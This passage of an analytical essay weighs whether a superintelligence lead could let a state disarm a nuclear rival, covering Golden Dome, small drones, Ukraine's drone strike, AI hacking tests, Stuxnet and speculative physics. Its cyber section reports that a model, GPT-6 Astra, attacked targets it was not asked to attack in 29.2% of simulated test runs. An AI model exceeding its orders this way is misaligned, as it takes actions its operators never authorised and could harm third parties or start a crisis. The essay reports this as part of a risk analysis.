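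The United States has begun to develop such interceptors as part of Golden Dome, a national missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Twelve companies are competing to build them. Components have passed ground tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), and flight tests should begin in 2027. The first attempt to intercept a target should follow in 2029, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sets funds and dates for secret Golden Dome space programme*.

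Trump's order called for a defence against every kind of missile attack from any country, but the Pentagon's near-term aims are much more modest. By 2028 it wants to protect national leaders from a surprise attack and the country from an attack by a state such as North Korea, mostly by connecting systems it already has. It plans to add newer technology by 2035.

The general in charge of Golden Dome puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The figures cover different systems, since the Budget Office priced everything in Trump's order and the Pentagon refused to brief it on the actual design. Even the $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). Funding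 is also uncertain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) quotes the project's deputy director as unconcerned, but the general had warned in August that the funding dispute put the project at risk.

Golden Dome gives an idea of the missile defence the United States can build without superintelligence. A leading country with automated factories and much cheaper rockets could build a far larger version. But a rival that saw the satellites being launched could respond by building more missiles, or weapons that avoid missile defences, like Russia's nuclear torpedo. The defence would be most useful against the few warheads the rival had left after a first strike.

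### Drones the size of mice

For Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized sabotage drones, the main difficulty is energy. In still air, a battery-powered aircraft can fly a distance of roughly:

*e* × *f* × *η* × *r* / *g*

Here *e* is the energy in each kilogram of battery, *f* is the battery's share of the aircraft's weight, *η* is the share of the battery's energy that moves the aircraft forward, *r* is the ratio of lift to drag, and *g* is the strength of gravity. A good lithium battery holds about 250 watt-hours per kilogram. If the battery makes up 30% of the weight, half its energy moves the aircraft forward and the lift is four times the drag, the range is about 55 kilometres.

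Although the formula doesn't include size, a tiny aircraft has a lower *r* than a large one because small wings produce more drag for the same lift. Helicopters also have a lower *r* than aircraft with wings. The Black Hornet 3, a 33-gram helicopter that several armies use for scouting, flies for about 25 minutes at up to 21 kilometres an hour. That gives it a range of about nine kilometres, far less than the distance from the sea to China's largest missile fields, which are more than 1,000 kilometres inland.

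This limit comes from batteries rather than the laws of physics. Petrol holds nearly 50 times as much energy per kilogram as a battery, though an engine wastes most of it. A ruby-throated hummingbird weighs less than a mouse and can fly about 800 kilometres across the Gulf of Mexico on stored fat. Nobody can build an engine that small and efficient, but a superintelligence might be able to.

A drone could also recharge on the way. Suppose it weighs 25 grams and has an eight-gram battery that holds two watt-hours. In a sunny place, a solar panel of 20 square centimetres would take about a day to fill the battery. If the drone flew nine kilometres a day, it would need nearly four months to travel 1,000 kilometres. A leader two years ahead could wait that long, but one a few months ahead might not.

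Energy also limits what the drone can do when it arrives. A computer that uses one watt would drain the battery in two hours, so the drone would have to spend most of its time in sleep mode. A small radio with a small antenna has a short range, and any signal could reveal the drone, so it would often have to act without instructions. It could carry only a few grams, which might be enough to damage exposed electronics but not to break through the lid of an American missile silo, which weighs about 100 tonnes. It could not reach a submarine at sea.

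Such drones would probably be more useful for spying than for sabotage. A few of them near a garrison could report when mobile missile launchers left, which would help with the search for them.

The more drones the leader sends, the harder it is to keep them secret. If each of a million drones had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being found and recognised, the rival would find ten on average, and the chance that it found none would be about 1 in 22,000. Once it found one, it could disperse its launchers and search its bases. The leader would therefore do better to send as few drones as the job required.

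### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

In June 2025, Ukraine showed how short-range drones can reach distant targets. Its security service hid 117 small drones in trucks and launched them close to Russian air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while two American officials told Reuters that the drones hit as many as 20 and destroyed about ten. Independent analysts using satellite images and video could confirm about a dozen aircraft destroyed or badly damaged.

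Several of these were nuclear-capable bombers, so the attack damaged one leg of Russia's nuclear triad. It also took a nuclear power by surprise, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that small machines can get past a country's borders. Ukraine did this without superintelligence, using drones that cost far less than a bomber.

But bombers on a runway are probably the easiest nuclear targets. They are large, thin-skinned, full of fuel and parked in the open. A drone with a small explosive can destroy one but would not damage a closed silo. Even so, most of Russia's bombers survived. The operation reached only a handful of bases, and President Zelensky said it had taken a year and a half to prepare. A disarming strike would also need another way to deal with submarines and silos.

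Russia could also make a second attack much harder by building shelters, moving its aircraft more often and inspecting trucks. The bombers were vulnerable mainly because Russia had not taken cheap precautions, and a country that feared a disarming strike would be more likely to take them.

### What the 2026 cyber tests measured

Aschenbrenner bases his claim that a lead of a few months could be decisive on hacking, because software needs no factories and can spread in seconds. AI became much better at hacking in 2026. OpenAI rates the danger from its models' hacking skills, and its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated a new model as "High" for the first time in February. GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach the top level, "Critical", in September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

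The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets these levels, rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. This capability is close to what Aschenbrenner predicted, and it arrived before superintelligence. But a model that can break into many well-protected systems may not be able to break into the few particular ones that a disarming attack would have to succeed against.

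The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also studied Astra before its release. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets it had not been asked to attack, through software those targets relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The Institute ran the test in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber requests switched off.

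Astra attacked without being told to, so the 29.2% reflects both its skill and its tendency to exceed its orders. It might succeed more often if told to attack. The result is also a warning to any government considering using such a system near nuclear weapons, because an AI that attacks unauthorised targets could start an unintended nuclear crisis.

Astra could explore the simulated network freely, but an attacker can't safely rehearse on a rival's real command system. The tests measured only attacks on software, but a command system also includes officers, written orders, and radios that work without the internet.

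### Isolated command systems

Isolating a control system from the internet makes a cyber attack harder but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009, although the plant's control system was not connected to the internet. It probably disabled about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there. The attackers needed years of preparation and detailed knowledge of the plant, and Iran soon replaced the broken machines. A country that lost the use of a ninth of its missiles for a few months could still retaliate with the rest.

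Countries also have more than one way to send a launch order. If an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling each of five independent routes, it has only a 59% chance of disabling them all. Its chances would be better if all five used the same software, because it might be able to disable them all through one unknown flaw. A country can reduce this danger by using different equipment on each route, including very old equipment. Until 2019, part of the American system for sending orders to nuclear forces ran on 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks.

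Blocking a launch order might not prevent a launch. If a cyber attack silenced the British government for long enough, a submarine commander might open the prime minister's letter of instructions, which could order retaliation. The attack could therefore cause the launch it was meant to prevent. To stop that, the attacker would have to disable the missiles, which would be hard because the computers on a submerged submarine are about as isolated as computers can be.

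The 2026 results make it much more plausible that a leader could cripple systems connected to the outside world. Armed forces use many of these to move fuel, schedule trains and order spare parts, and losing them would be a serious blow in a conventional war. Aschenbrenner's phrase about shutting down militaries is reasonable for forces that depend on such systems, but much less so for nuclear forces, which their owners have designed to work after the rest of the country has stopped.

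A lead of months in AI would be most dangerous if the leader had already spent years getting into its rival's command system. Better AI might then quickly find a way to use access that human hackers had been unable to exploit. The rival would not know in advance that the access could be used, and its own AI might not find the flaw in time. But the advantage would depend as much on the earlier spying as on the better AI.

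The effects of even a successful attack of this kind might last only hours or days, until engineers restored the system or officers found another way to send orders. The leader would have to destroy the missiles before orders could reach them again. With a lead of only a few months, it would have roughly the weapons it has today, and it still wouldn't know where all the submarines were.

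## Weapons beyond currently foreseeable physics

Missile defence, small drones and hacking all rely on effects that engineers already use. Aschenbrenner also expects weapons that nobody can yet imagine. Situational Awareness predicts weapons of mass destruction a thousand times more powerful than before, impenetrable missile defences, and a way to deactivate every nuclear weapon from a distance. These three would require very different kinds of advances.

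### Three kinds of advance

Better engineering improves the cost, strength or accuracy of effects that already work in some machine. An impenetrable missile defence would be this kind of advance, whether it used interceptors or lasers. In 2010 a laser in the nose of a converted American airliner shot down a ballistic missile in a test. The Pentagon later cancelled the aircraft, largely because the laser was too weak to work from a safe distance. A stronger laser needs no new physics, although its light would still spread out. At a range of 1,000 kilometres, infrared light from a mirror one metre wide makes a spot more than two metres across, so it heats the target slowly.

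Physicists understand some other effects well, but nobody has made them practical. The laser was once an example. Einstein described the effect behind it in 1917, but nobody built a working laser until 1960.

Undiscovered physics would be a particle, force or phenomenon that nobody knows about yet.

| Example | Kind of advance | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Impenetrable missile defence | better engineering | stronger lasers or more interceptors, and a way to see through decoys |
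| Nuclear arsenals many times larger | better engineering | factories and materials |
| Far more energy per kilogram than a nuclear weapon | known effect, not practical | a way to make and store antimatter |
| Disabling warheads with a beam of neutrinos | known effect, not practical | an accelerator far beyond any yet built |
| Disabling warheads by some unknown means | undiscovered physics | the discovery |

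Aschenbrenner also expects new biological weapons. They would come from better engineering, since living things run on known chemistry.

### The case for surprise

Aschenbrenner opens his military chapter with Winston Churchill, who asked in 1924 whether a bomb no bigger than an orange might one day destroy a block of buildings. Nobody then knew how to make one. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, less than seven years later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if history had moved ten times faster, the first test would have come around 200 days after the discovery. At that speed, a state with a one-year lead could find a new effect and test a weapon before its rival had superintelligence, provided its experiments and factories kept pace.

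The rival might also get less warning than governments had in 1939. Scientists published the discovery of fission, so physicists in several countries soon realised that a bomb might be possible. The owners of a superintelligence would probably publish nothing. A lack of publications can also reveal a secret. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he warned Stalin. But Flyorov already knew to look for papers on fission, and the rival might not know which subject to check.

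Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a more general argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the less advanced side in a conflict can't foresee what will defeat it, because it lacks the necessary knowledge. In one passage, Aztecs argue about a hypothetical enemy. Real Aztecs had never seen gunpowder, so they couldn't have predicted cannons from what they knew about spears, however carefully they thought. Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a conflict with the AI itself. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. But the reasoning also applies to a state whose rival has superintelligence.

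The hostile blogger Internet of Bugs complains in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* that no experiment could refute arguments like these. That is a good reason not to base a forecast on them, since they would support predicting any weapon equally well, but it doesn't make them false. Kannegieter is more moderate and treats as an open question whether an AI that turned against humanity would win.

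Yudkowsky and Soares know the obvious objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on their book's website, lists it among the questions the book answers.

### Carroll's reply

Unlike the Aztecs, modern physicists have a theory of matter that they can use to work out what is possible. It combines Einstein's account of gravity with the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and the other known forces. Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that this theory is complete for everyday purposes.

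Sean Carroll's argument relies on the modern theory being an effective field theory, which means that it specifies the range of energies over which it should hold. Newton's law of gravity did not indicate where it would fail, and astronomers found out only by measuring the orbit of Mercury. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts (eV) per particle, and nuclear reactions up to about 10^8 eV. Experiments at particle colliders have checked the theory up to about 10^11 eV, a thousand times higher, so even a nuclear explosion is well within the tested range.

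An unknown particle could still matter if it affected ordinary atoms. According to quantum field theory, colliding electrons with their antiparticles can create any particle that interacts with electrons. Physicists have searched for new particles this way, and the results rule out any unknown light particle that interacts with matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10^21 that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits an atom. An unknown force that reached farther than a tenth of a millimetre would have to be weaker than gravity.

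New physics almost certainly exists, since nobody knows what dark matter is, but Carroll expects it to be hard to use. Undiscovered particles either barely interact with ordinary matter or require enormous accelerators to make and then decay almost instantly. He says the last new particle or force that engineers put to use was arguably the pion, discovered in 1947. Colliders haven't found anything since then that breaks the Standard Model. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (2026), a physicist concedes that the search is giving no positive results but denies that it is a waste of time. Cosmic rays also strike the atmosphere with far more energy than any collider can produce, so if a few energetic particles could set off some violent new effect, they would probably have done so already.

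*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, objects that the leading minds of many eras would have said the same, including the ancient Greeks and the physicists who followed Newton. Carroll had already answered this in a magazine column, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood*. He wrote that a century earlier anyone could point to ordinary things that physics couldn't explain, such as why the Sun shines and why tables are solid, but that nobody can name such an example now.

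Fission is weaker evidence for surprise than it first appears, because physicists had known since about 1900 that radium gives off heat for years without burning. They knew that atoms held a great deal of energy long before they knew how to release it, so Churchill was making an informed guess. No similar puzzle today points to a new source of energy that an army could use.

Carroll admits that his argument would fail if, for example, some force depended on how particles were arranged, though he sees little reason to expect one. More importantly, he claims to know the laws but not everything they allow, which he compares to knowing the rules of chess without being a grandmaster. Physicists still can't fully explain high-temperature superconductors, which experimenters discovered in 1986, but they are confident that these materials obey the known laws. A superintelligence might find many more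 such phenomena. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore be right that the weaker side wouldn't see its defeat coming, even if Carroll is right about the laws.

### How much more energy a weapon could release

Known physics also limits how much energy an explosive can release. The maximum, given by Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*², is about 9 × 10^16 joules per kilogram. The table gives rounded textbook figures for fuel that reacts completely.

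| Source | Joules per kilogram | Compared with TNT |
|---|---|---|
| TNT | 4.2 × 10^6 | 1 |
| Fission of uranium | 8 × 10^13 | 20 million |
| Fusion of two forms of hydrogen | 3.4 × 10^14 | 80 million |
| Antimatter meeting an equal mass of matter | 9 × 10^16 | 20 billion |

Fission releases about 20 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and fusion releases four times as much as fission. Converting all mass to energy, the absolute limit, would release about 270 times as much as fusion, so a thousandfold increase over fusion fuel is impossible. The possible increase over whole warheads is somewhat larger, because a warhead releases less energy per kilogram than its fuel could.

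Only antimatter reaches the physical limit on energy per kilogram, but it can't be mined, and making it takes more energy than it releases. Antimatter made at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, holds roughly one ten-billionth of the energy used to produce it. At that efficiency, making a single gram would take more than 10,000 years of the world's current electricity generation. Superintelligence might improve the process enormously, but the owner would still have to store a substance that explodes if it touches its container.

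A much bigger bomb would also be less useful than it sounds. The distance at which blast destroys buildings grows only with the cube root of the bomb's yield, the energy it releases. A bomb with a thousand times the yield reaches ten times as far and destroys 100 times the area. Ten 100-kiloton warheads destroy about twice the area that a single one-megaton warhead does, with the same total yield.

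The same rule explains why nuclear yields fell as missiles became more accurate. If a warhead lands half as far from its target, it can do the same damage with an eighth of the yield. The American Titan II missile of the 1960s, which often missed by about a kilometre, carried a warhead of about nine megatons. A warhead on today's far more accurate Minuteman III has a yield of about 300 kilotons, about a thirtieth as much. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961 but never made it a standard weapon.

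A leader that wanted more destructive power would probably do better to build more weapons of existing kinds. Aschenbrenner also suggests that new kinds of nuclear weapon might let arsenals grow by orders of magnitude. Biological weapons don't depend on stored energy, so the limits in the table don't apply to them. But neither larger arsenals nor biological weapons would by themselves stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

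### A neutrino beam through the Earth

Deactivating nuclear warheads from a distance would prevent retaliation, but some form of radiation or force would have to reach them. Rock, metal and seawater block most kinds of radiation, and the two nuclear forces hardly reach beyond an atom's nucleus. Neutrinos can pass through the whole Earth because they almost never interact with matter, but for the same reason they would normally pass through a warhead without affecting it.

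Neutrinos interact more often at higher energies. *Destruction of Nuclear Bombs Using Ultra-High Energy Neutrino Beam* (Sugawara, Hagura and Sanami, 2003) proposed using this effect against nuclear weapons. At about 10^15 eV, a neutrino typically travels the Earth's diameter before it hits something, so an accelerator could send a beam through the planet towards a bomb on the far side. Some of the neutrinos would hit the last few metres of ground in front of the bomb and produce a shower of other particles, which would cause nuclear reactions in the bomb.

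Sugawara and colleagues acknowledge that with magnets of roughly the strength available in 2003, the accelerator would be about 1,000 kilometres around, which they call "totally ridiculous". The largest accelerator today, at CERN, has a 27-kilometre ring, and CERN physicists want a successor with a 91-kilometre ring. The beam might need more than 50 gigawatts of power, which they say is more than Great Britain's total. They put the cost at $100 billion or more and say the technology might take a century to develop. A much smaller machine wouldn't work, because at a tenth of the energy the beam would deliver only a ten-thousandth of the heat.

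Sugawara and colleagues calculated that the beam would make a bomb explode with about 3% of its full strength, which for a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima equals about 450 tonnes of TNT. They were not sure whether a hydrogen bomb would break or explode fully. *Neutrino Counter Nuclear Weapon* (2008) judged the beam unlikely in the near future and its radiation too dangerous to be politically acceptable. It suggested instead making a beam of neutrinos and a beam of antineutrinos annihilate each other at the target, but these particles also hardly ever collide with each other.

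Even a working machine would be a poor way to disarm a nuclear power. It would need a few minutes for each bomb; at three minutes each, 600 warheads would take 30 hours, and the first explosion would warn the rival. The beam would be only about two metres wide at the target, so the attacker would need to know almost exactly where each warhead was. A submarine moving at five knots would cross the beam in less than a second.

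Superintelligence and robot factories could remove some of these obstacles. The Pentagon already expects to spend $185 billion on Golden Dome, so a rich state could afford $100 billion, though nobody can reliably estimate a machine's cost before knowing how to design it. Time is a bigger problem. A century of research would take ten years at ten times the old pace, and finishing it within a three-year lead would require a pace more than 30 times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that progress in high-energy physics will speed up less than in many other fields, because its experiments are slow and expensive. Rivals would also notice a ring 1,000 kilometres around, and could attack it before anyone switched it on.

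### Whether the argument needs new physics

Aschenbrenner says his main case doesn't depend on remotely deactivating nuclear weapons. Situational Awareness lists better sensors, drones and interceptors first, then mentions remote deactivation as an extra possibility that he hasn't counted. The problems with the neutrino beam therefore barely weaken his main case.

New physics becomes more important if the ordinary methods fail. Let *a* be the chance that a leader could disarm its rival by ordinary means, and *u* the chance that it could do so with some unknown effect. If the two are independent, the total chance is:

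1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *u*)

Suppose *u* is 2%. If *a* is 60%, the unknown effect raises the total only to 60.8%. If *a* is 1%, the total is about 3%, and most of it comes from the unknown effect. Someone who thinks the ordinary methods would almost certainly fail can still worry about a surprise. But to call disarmament likely, as Aschenbrenner does, that person would have to put *u* at about one half, and nobody has evidence for a figure that high. A new discovery might also help the defender, for example by making submarines harder to find.

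Pruet and colleagues say it is unresolved when and how AI will speed up militarily important science. Their example, much better sensors for finding submarines, doesn't depend on new physics. A surprise within a lead of two or three years would probably also rely on known physics, since the leader could begin designing the weapon at once instead of first having to discover the physics behind it.
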